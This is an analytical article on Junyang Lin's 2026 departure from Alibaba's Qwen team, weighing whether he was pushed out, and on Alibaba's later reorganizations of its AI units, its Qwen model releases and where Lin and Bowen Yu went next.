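Qwen members and people from the lab's other teams attended the emergency meeting with three executives: Wu, chief people officer Fang Jiang, and Jingren Zhou. Dayiheng Liu, a Qwen technical lead, spoke for several members. Their questions covered the plan to split the team, Hao Zhou's arrival, the direction of future models and the allocation of resources, including computing power.

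The executives replied that Qwen was expanding and that the changes had nothing to do with internal politics. Jiang said, in Geopolitechs' translation, that new people "will inevitably change the formation of the team". She accepted that the company had communicated the change poorly and added, "We may not have handled this properly."

This account is compatible with LatePost's report that Lin's job was shrinking. Suppose Alibaba doubled a team of 100 people and divided it evenly among four leads. Jiang could truthfully call that an expansion, even though Lin would go from managing all 100 people to managing 50 and could fairly call it a demotion.

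The denial of internal politics is harder to assess. The executives had an obvious reason to make it, and neither English version of 36Kr's report describes any evidence they offered. Whether the denial is true also depends on whether "politics" includes an honest disagreement between two managers about how to organize a lab, after which the one with less authority loses part of his team.

At the meeting, Wu said, "I should have known about this earlier." Geopolitechs prints the remark above the account of the meeting, without the question that prompted it, so it's unclear what "this" referred to. Wu might have meant Lin's intention to resign, the staff's unhappiness about the split or the shortage of computing power. If he meant the resignation, he presumably hadn't ordered it. The remark is much weaker evidence about Jingren Zhou, who was Lin's direct manager and ran the lab that had planned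 the split.

The executives also addressed whether Lin could come back. Recode China AI reports that the HR chief rejected the idea, saying that nobody is put on a pedestal and that the company wouldn't make exceptions at any cost. A commentary on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, gives a longer version based on leaked information, which says the company could not accept "irrational demands to retain them at any cost". Neither English version of 36Kr's report includes this exchange, and the two accounts that do may draw on the same leak.

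If the longer wording is accurate, Jiang was answering a demand, but it isn't clear who made it. Lin might have set conditions for staying, or his colleagues might have pressed the company to keep him. Some of them had been posting "Qwen is nothing without its people", adapting a line that OpenAI employees used in 2023 after the board fired their chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned within days, partly because most of the staff threatened to leave. Jiang's answer ruled out a similar return for Lin.

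### Chen Cheng's post

The strongest public evidence that Lin was pushed out came from Chen Cheng, who replied to Lin's announcement, "I know leaving wasn't your choice". Some outlets print the name as Chen Chang. Taibo identifies Chen as a Qwen contributor and a maintainer of ModelScope, Alibaba's site for sharing models. Chen also wrote that the two had just launched the small models together and that Qwen was unimaginable without Lin.

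Chen Cheng had worked beside Lin on a release that week and could have heard about his situation from him directly, or could have inferred it from the planned split, which several employees knew about. No account places Chen Cheng in a conversation between Lin and his managers, and the post doesn't describe one. Chen Cheng might have written "I know" because of inside information, or to console a friend.

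The wording of Chen Cheng's post is also ambiguous. Saying that someone didn't choose to leave can mean that the company told him to go, or that he resigned because the job had become unacceptable. The post therefore counts only against the view that Lin left because he preferred to do something else.

Feng saw the timing as further evidence. Lin was releasing models one night and gone the next, which looked to him more like "a sudden internal power move" than a planned change of career. However, a team lead who had already decided to resign might well wait until a release was finished, and Lin submitted his resignation the afternoon after the models came out.

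### Dismissal, a reduced job or a free choice

Alibaba might have dismissed Lin and let him present it as a resignation. He might have resigned because the company was taking away much of his job. Or he might have been ready to leave anyway, in which case a friend misread his reasons. The table compares how well the reported facts fit each possibility.

| Reported fact | Alibaba dismissed him | He resigned over a reduced job | He wanted to leave anyway |
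|---|---|---|---|
| He submitted a resignation | Possible, if Alibaba asked for it | Fits | Fits |
| The resignation surprised management | Hard to explain | Fits, if managers underestimated his objections | Fits |
| He and management were still talking on March 4 | Possible, if they were settling terms | Fits | Possible |
| The HR chief refused to keep him at any cost | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Chen Cheng wrote that it wasn't his choice | Fits | Fits | Hard to explain |
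| He was recruiting in late February | Fits | Fits | Hard to explain |

According to Cheng, 36Kr confirmed that Lin submitted his resignation and contrasted this with rumors that he had been forced out. TechNode also reported the resignation, crediting LatePost. Companies often let senior people resign instead of firing them, so the resignation alone doesn't prove that Lin left voluntarily, though 36Kr's report is often treated as proof that he did.

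Management's reaction is better evidence. LatePost reported that the decision surprised Alibaba. 36Kr reported that senior managers were still in close contact with Lin the next day and that he might stay. Companies don't usually leave that open just after forcing someone out. Both reports come from unnamed sources, and executives had an interest in appearing surprised. Even so, a planned dismissal would normally come with a successor and a prepared statement, but Alibaba had to call an emergency meeting, and Hao Zhou's role was still undecided.

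If Lin was dismissed, one possible motive was his public pessimism in January about China's chances of leading in AI. Recode China AI wrote that people inside Alibaba would have noticed such remarks but doubted that they directly caused his exit. None of the reports cites anyone who says that executives wanted him gone because of the remarks.

One reason to think Lin left by choice is that he had good prospects elsewhere. LatePost reported that several investors and large companies had already been in contact with him, some offering jobs and others hoping he would start a company. A ByteDance executive told 36Kr that he was worth at least $100 million. The Next Web's *The man who built Qwen has a new lab* cites a report by The Information that by May he was seeking several hundred million dollars at a $2 billion valuation. In November Bloomberg put the valuation at $5 billion, according to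 TechNode's *Ex-Qwen chief’s Pragmatik Labs raises funding at $5 billion valuation* (2026).

These offers show that Lin had other options, but not that he had been planning to leave. He named no next job in March, and his company didn't appear until August. About a week before he resigned, he was still looking for people to work on the coding models, which he had taken over after Hui left. Sources close to him told LatePost that he "really loved Qwen". An outside offer also doesn't explain why he resigned in the week when the plan to split his team was causing open tension.

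That timing fits a resignation over a reduced job. LatePost wrote that the decision "likely has something to do" with the restructuring, and Zhang called the two closely related. The insider Lu interviewed blamed competition with other leads, but that competition would also have threatened Lin's position. A resignation over a reduced job is consistent with Lin resigning freely, his managers being surprised that he would go that far, and a colleague feeling that they had left him no choice.

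It would also explain the HR chief's refusal. Alibaba seems to have been willing to talk to Lin but not to change the plan for him. LatePost reported that the company believed the organization's needs came before any individual's preferences. If Lin's condition for staying was to keep the Qwen team whole, the March 4 talks were unlikely to succeed.

On this evidence, Lin most likely resigned over a reduced job, and a dismissal is unlikely. It is less clear whether Jingren Zhou reorganized the lab expecting Lin to accept a smaller role, or knew that Lin would probably leave and went ahead anyway. The second would be close to a dismissal, and nothing reported from the meeting rules it out.

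### Whether this was ordinary turnover

Tongyi Lab had been losing senior people for some time, so Lin's departure might not have needed a special explanation. Taibo lists four earlier exits since mid-2024, and the table also includes those from 2026.

| Left Alibaba | Person | Job | Next employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Chang Zhou | Technical head of large models | ByteDance |
| February 2025 | Zhijie Yan | Head of speech | JD.com |
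| April 2025 | Liefeng Bo | Head of applied vision | Tencent, reportedly |
| December 2025 | Fei Huang | Head of language processing | Not given |
| January 2026 | Binyuan Hui | Head of coding models | Meta |
| March 2026 | Bowen Yu | Head of post-training | ByteDance |
| March 2026 | Junyang Lin | Technical lead of Qwen | His own company |

Some of these are the dates when news of the departure came out. Recode China AI puts Chang Zhou's exit in early 2025, but Caixin and Taibo both put it in 2024.

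Most of the people whose next job is known went to competitors, and money was clearly part of the reason. According to the MEXC commentary, Chang Zhou left to start a business and then accepted an eight-figure annual salary at ByteDance, presumably in yuan. Alibaba began arbitration against him under a non-compete agreement, which limits where a former employee can work. Yu's quick move to ByteDance and Hui's to Meta fit this pattern.

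Lin's departure fits it less well, because he left without a new employer. The timing is also unlikely to be a coincidence. The first five exits in the table were spread over about 18 months, roughly one every three to four months. If senior people left at that rate independently of each other, the chance of a second exit within two days of any given one would be about 2%. Taibo describes its list as incomplete, so the true figure would be somewhat higher, but Lin and Yu almost certainly had a reason in common. The obvious candidate is the planned split, which would have affected both of their jobs.

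Recode China AI describes the 2026 departures as a third wave. The first came with the 2022 layoffs at DAMO Academy, which also lost its associate dean, Rong Jin, and its head of language processing, Luo Si. Alibaba was cutting costs then, but in 2026 it was promising to hire.

By January 2026 the lab had lost its heads of speech, applied vision and language processing, as well as Qwen's coding lead. After that many departures, a lab head has good reason to regroup the remaining people, and regrouping gives more of them a reason to leave. Feng made a similar point about the lab's original core, which he thought Alibaba had repeatedly destabilized. Ordinary turnover may therefore help explain why Alibaba wanted to reorganize, but it doesn't explain why Lin resigned that week.

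### What those involved have said since

By early December 2026, Lin had given no known public explanation for his departure, not even in the essay he published afterward. When he announced Pragmatik Labs on X in August, he explained the company's name and thanked its investors. The Next Web reported that he didn't respond to a request for comment.

Others have offered explanations for Lin's departure. 凤凰网 wrote in August that he had left on his own initiative, but the same article, relying on LatePost's March report, blamed a conflict between Alibaba's organization and his technical judgment. The Next Web pointed out that the future of open-weight models at Alibaba, which Lin had championed, looked uncertain around the time he left. On March 5, while he was still there, Alibaba promised to keep its open-source strategy, so a disagreement over openness would have to have been about more than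 the official policy.

The August coverage of Lin's company doesn't quote Yu or Chen Cheng on what happened in March. Chen Cheng could clear up one part of the dispute by explaining whether he said "I know" because Lin had told him something or because he was guessing. Only Lin and his managers can say what Alibaba offered him between his resignation on March 3 and Wu's approval two days later.

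## What Alibaba did with the teams after March 2026

After Lin left, Alibaba could divide the Qwen team by training stage and modality, as Tongyi Lab had planned. It rearranged its AI businesses several times by November 2026, and most of the changes moved the model teams closer to Eddie Wu, the group's chief executive. None of its announcements described the planned split, so the best evidence of what happened inside the Qwen team is who led each part of the work.

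### The March 5 letter and the interim leaders

In a letter to staff on March 5, Eddie Wu set up a task force to speed up work on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that Alibaba builds its products on. Che and Chen name its coordinators as Eddie Wu, Jingren Zhou and Zeming Wu, the group's chief technology officer. Li lists Zeming Wu under another name, Fan Yu. The three could call on resources from across the group. Eddie Wu also promised to spend more on research, recruit leading researchers and keep the open-source strategy, though neither article reports a promise to open every model.

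The task force addressed the shortages that employees had complained about the day before, but it did not settle who would run pretraining or post-training. Jingren Zhou continued to run Tongyi Lab, and his boss and the group's technology chief would now help him find resources for it.

He also temporarily took over Lin's job. CnTechPost wrote that he would temporarily take over Tongyi Lab, but he already ran the lab, so the temporary role was presumably leading the Qwen team. LatePost, as 杨 retells it, reported that he was acting head of Qwen and that Dayiheng Liu ran pretraining and was also looking after post-training and coding.

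The plan would have given pretraining and post-training separate heads, but Liu now ran both, plus the coding models that Lin had run since January. Jingren Zhou still gained the direct control that the split would have given him, because there was nobody between him and the people running each stage.

According to Geopolitechs' translation of LatePost's first report, Hao Zhou was taking over from Bowen Yu. If he was already leading the research, post-training was partly separate. Putting all three functions under Liu also does not prove that Alibaba had changed its mind, because Lin, Yu and Binyuan Hui had all left and Liu may simply have been the most senior Qwen lead remaining. But the arrangement lasted at least until June, when 钛媒体 still listed all three functions under Liu.

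### Alibaba Token Hub

On March 16 Alibaba created Alibaba Token Hub (ATH), a business group that Eddie Wu runs himself. Reuters' *Alibaba CEO takes helm of new AI-focused business group* (2026) lists its five units, and PYMNTS's *Alibaba Consolidates AI Divisions to Power the Agent Economy* explains what they do, based on Alibaba's press release. Tongyi Lab builds the models, and the MaaS business line builds the technical infrastructure for AI. The Qwen Business Unit makes the consumer assistant, and a new unit called Wukong makes a work platform for companies. The fifth unit explores new applications.

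Despite the shared name, the Qwen Business Unit was separate from the Qwen model team. The model team stayed in Tongyi Lab, which Jingren Zhou continued to lead, according to the AI-generated digest of Caixin Global's *Alibaba Consolidates AI Efforts Into New Token Hub Unit* (2026).

The cloud business lost the most. LexisNexis' *Alibaba’s AI strategy shift comes into focus with big bets on agents* says the change separated Alibaba's AI businesses from its cloud arm. Eddie Wu gained direct authority over the lab, the app and the sale of access to models, all of which needed chips. The startups that rented machines from Alibaba Cloud were still customers of a different group, so the conflict that employees had described on March 4 was now between two business groups instead of within one.

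Reuters noted that the change followed questions about Alibaba's AI strategy after Lin's exit. The change put a new manager above the lab, but the reports on it don't mention any change to the groups inside.

### The April committee and the new business unit

Alibaba's next change came on April 8, when it set up a technology committee for the whole group, led by Eddie Wu. The committee would allocate computing power and talent centrally, according to Chen's Yicai article, *Alibaba CEO Eddie Wu to Head Firm’s New AI Steering Committee*.

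Taibo's *Alibaba AI changes its formation again* gives the members' duties. Jingren Zhou became chief AI architect. Zeming Wu took charge of the group's business technology and its platform for running AI models. Feifei Li (not the Stanford computer scientist) became responsible for Alibaba Cloud's technology and AI infrastructure. The digest of Caixin Global's *Alibaba Revamps AI Structure With New Tech Committee* (2026) adds that Li replaced Jingren Zhou as the cloud arm's chief technology officer and that Zeming Wu gave up running Taobao's fast-delivery business to focus on AI.

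On the same day, Alibaba turned Tongyi Lab into the Tongyi Large Model Business Unit under Jingren Zhou. He had given up his cloud post but stayed in charge of the models, and now had more time for them. A four-person committee that included Zhou decided how many chips the unit would get, so he couldn't promise his teams more, though he could settle disputes between them, as the March plan had assumed he would.

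The new name also suggested a more commercial role. CnTechPost's *Alibaba restructures AI leadership, upgrades Tongyi Lab to business unit* (2026) reported that Eddie Wu had recently told investors he expected annual cloud and AI revenue to pass $100 billion within five years, with growth driven mainly by selling access to models. Alibaba's shares in Hong Kong rose 6.75% that day. The coverage describes the lab's new status and its head, but not its internal groups.

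### Token Foundry and Jingren Zhou's move

Jingren Zhou led the new business unit for two months. On June 8 Alibaba merged it with Future Life Lab to form Token Foundry, which Eddie Wu oversees directly. Future Life Lab had belonged to the shopping business, Taobao and Tmall Group, according to Dou's *Alibaba Tightens AI Organization Further by Setting Up Token Foundry Unit* (2026). Bo Zheng moved with the lab and brought Happy Horse and another project, Happy Oyster, according to DoNews's *阿里宣布合并通义大模型事业部和未来生活实验室，周靖人将担任首席科学家* (2026).

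Jingren Zhou became Alibaba's chief scientist and began setting up a research institute for longer-term work. Alibaba described the title as its highest academic honor in technology. 钛媒体's *高管花式退场，阿里AI不需要“一号位”* called the move both a promotion and a real loss of power, because he no longer managed the core model team. That seems right, since in March he had stood to gain more from the split than anyone else, and three months later he controlled none of the groups it would have created.

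The same article relayed a June 13 report that he had applied to resign. Alibaba denied the report, and on September 10 he spoke at a conference in Shanghai as chief scientist, according to 正见TrueView's *周靖人走下主舞台* (2026).

Token Foundry put more teams under one manager, including the makers of the video models Happy Horse and Wan. DIGITIMES suggested that this could help Alibaba coordinate staff, computing power and product plans, but noted that Alibaba hadn't given this as its reason. The two video teams could still duplicate each other's work, and no account reports that Alibaba merged them.

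By August, Alibaba had grouped its AI businesses into two blocks under Eddie Wu, 正见TrueView reported. One combined the cloud business with T-Head, Alibaba's chip subsidiary. The other combined the model labs with the Qwen app and office products. The model labs were therefore still separate from the cloud business, and no one below Wu managed both.

### A new head for the language models

Qwen had no permanent lead for more than six months. On September 21 the agenda for the Apsara Conference, Alibaba's yearly cloud event, listed Dayiheng Liu as head of the Qwen language model project in Token Foundry. Two employees confirmed the appointment to The Information and said it made the team's leadership clearer after several reorganizations.

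Liu finished a doctorate at Sichuan University in 2020, worked briefly at Huawei and joined DAMO Academy in 2021. According to 字母榜, he led development of the Qwen language models from the first generation to Qwen3.5. It describes him as more reserved than Lin and as one of the few people on the team who had worked across pretraining, post-training and coding. Alibaba had therefore chosen an insider whose experience was about as broad as Lin's and who had questioned executives about the split in March.

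Liu's title covers only language models, so it is narrower than Lin's old job. But at the conference on September 22, Liu presented plans for nearly everything Lin had overseen, including images, speech and models that combine them, and for some things Lin hadn't, such as music. He may have been presenting other managers' work. In 2025 Jingren Zhou gave the whole 50-minute technical presentation himself. In 2026 four other people shared it.

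### Whether the split happened

In November, an article falsely claimed that Hao Zhou had left Alibaba. The Qwen team denied it on November 27 and pointed out that the article had used the wrong Chinese character in his name. TechNode described Zhou as Qwen's post-training chief, so post-training had its own head again by then.

The coverage doesn't name Hao Zhou's manager. If he reports to Liu, the structure for language models is close to the one Alibaba had in February, with Liu in Lin's place and Zhou in Yu's. If he reports to Eddie Wu or another manager in Token Foundry, Alibaba has separated post-training from the rest of its language model work after all. The first is more likely, because it would be odd for a head of language models not to control post-training, although Lin was in roughly that position during his last weeks at Alibaba.

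| Work | Place in the March plan | Latest public information |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A separate group | Under Liu in June |
| Post-training | A separate group | Hao Zhou is its head, reporting line unknown |
| Coding models | Not reported | Under Liu in June |
| Image generation | A separate group, merged with Wan (36Kr) | Still releasing models as Qwen-Image in September |
| Speech | Merged with Bailing (36Kr, by implication) | Qwen-Audio-3.1 in Qwen's range in September |
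| Infrastructure | A separate department (字母榜) | Not reported |
| Robotics | Not reported | Not reported |

The rows on images and speech are weak evidence, because Alibaba can put the Qwen name on a model that Wan's or Bailing's staff built. 钛媒体's second June article treats the move from an integrated team to an assembly line as inevitable, but it relies on LatePost's report of the plan and cites nothing about the teams after March. On the public evidence, Alibaba did not carry out the full horizontal split. It removed the role of overall Qwen lead, moved the teams out of Jingren Zhou's control, and then appointed a new lead for the language models.

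### The models Alibaba released

Alibaba's release schedule shows no gap of six months or a year after Qwen lost its technical lead and its head of post-training in one week. Those losses might well have set the lab back that far, and Recode China AI asked in a March headline whether China's open-source moment was at risk.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standing | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | April 2 | First on a leaderboard that Caixin Global's digest doesn't name | Not reported |
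| Qwen3.7-Max | By mid-June | Top five internationally, best Chinese model for coding (钛媒体) | Apparently closed |
| Qwen3.8-27B | By late July | Not reported | Open |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Early August | First on one index for agents, seventh on a general one (字母榜) | Unclear |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | By September 22 | Not reported | Open |
| Qwen4-Max | Mid-November | Rivals Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, according to Alibaba | Closed |

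Qwen3.6-Plus came out about six weeks after the first Qwen3.5 model. Qwen3.7-Max and Qwen3.8-Max followed at intervals of roughly two months. Nusca contrasted this pace with that of the Chinese startup Moonshot, which took a year to go from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 (*Is Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max China's next top AI model?*, 2026). Version numbers are partly a marketing decision, so the larger steps are a better guide to the pace of development. Qwen3 to Qwen3.5 took about ten months, nearly all of it under Lin. Qwen3.5 to Qwen4-Max, which Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026), took about nine.

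The results were good but uneven. Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses 95 billion at a time. Alibaba said it narrowly beat Kimi K3 on important tests. 字母榜 reported that Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked it first for work as an agent but seventh for general ability. Qwen3.7 placed second in the world on Code Arena, a ranking of coding models.

Alibaba partly kept the promise about open models. By September it had opened more than 460 models, up from just over 400 in March, and Liu said that the first open model of the next generation would be Qwen4-27B. But it released Qwen4-Max without its weights. Alibaba had begun keeping its best models closed while Lin was still there. It is less clear whether Qwen3.8-Max has open weights. The Next Web wrote that Alibaba let developers customize it, which could mean either open weights or a paid service. The same article reported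 that Alibaba had moved back toward openness since Lin left and was trying to charge the heaviest users of its open models.

### What the releases can't settle

Releases didn't halt for long after Lin and Yu left, but losing them may still have done harm. Qwen3.6-Plus appeared 29 days after Lin announced his resignation, so he and Yu had probably overseen much of the work on it. Later models would be a better test, and the best would be Qwen4, which was in training by September. Qwen4 would still be an imperfect test, because Liu had led pretraining for years and some of the ideas may date from Lin's time.

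Alibaba also spent much more on computing, gave a central committee control over chips, kept hiring, and reorganized its teams in the same months that staff left. This makes the effect of the departures hard to separate from the effects of the other changes. If the departures slowed the team by two months and the new machines sped it up by two months, the release dates would be the same as if neither had happened.

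Liu told the conference that Qwen3.8-Max had run its own training experiments for more than a month with almost no human help. It built training data, designed tests and looked for faults, and over 33 rounds it raised a score on Artificial Analysis's tests from 40 to 45. He described this as an early stage, with people still involved. Even so, a lab needed fewer researcher hours for some jobs in September than in March, which could hide the effect of losing experienced people.

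Alibaba's chip designers and model builders were also working together by the end of the year. In January Lin had regretted that they once failed to do so. Liu said that Qwen3.8-Max had adapted its own software to a new T-Head design, so that each running copy handled 96% more work. In November Eddie Wu said that Alibaba was using T-Head's chips to train its next Qwen model, according to TechNode's *Alibaba uses its own chips to train next-generation Qwen model* (2026). The reorganization may have had little to do with the collaboration, since T-Head had been developing chips for years.

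Rankings are also hard to interpret because they depend on rivals. Qwen could improve quickly and still drop to seventh if six other models improved faster. Nobody can observe how the same models would have turned out if Lin had stayed and had the same chips.

### Where Lin and Yu went

The website of Lin's company, Pragmatik Labs, lists four areas, according to The Next Web: digital agents for office and research work, physical agents for real environments, basic research, and products that improve through use. Lin hasn't explained what the physical agents are, but the term usually refers to robots. Before he left Qwen, he started its robotics team, and the company's plan resembles that work. It also follows the argument of his March essay on agents. The name comes from pragmatics, the part of linguistics that studies meaning in context.

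The venture capital firms Gaorong Ventures and HSG led the first funding round. 字母榜 reports that each invested about $100 million and Tencent about $20 million, at a valuation of about $2 billion including the new money, which would give the three about 11% of the company. A fund financed entirely by the Shanghai government also invested, but neither article gives the amount. When Lin announced the company in August, it had no model, product or demonstration, so investors were paying mainly for his record at Qwen and the people he might recruit. Bloomberg reported that the valuation had risen to $5 billion by November.

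Yu took a more conventional job at ByteDance. GMT8 Press' *Exposing a thousand questions, Yu Bowen joins ByteDance* (2026) reported on March 12 that he leads post-training for the Seed division's team for visual models and multimodal interaction, and Tech Buzz China still listed him there in June. The job covers one stage of training for one group of modalities, which makes it narrower than his post at Qwen and similar to those the split would have created. Yu therefore probably didn't object in principle to working in a lab organized that way, whatever he thought of Alibaba's plan.
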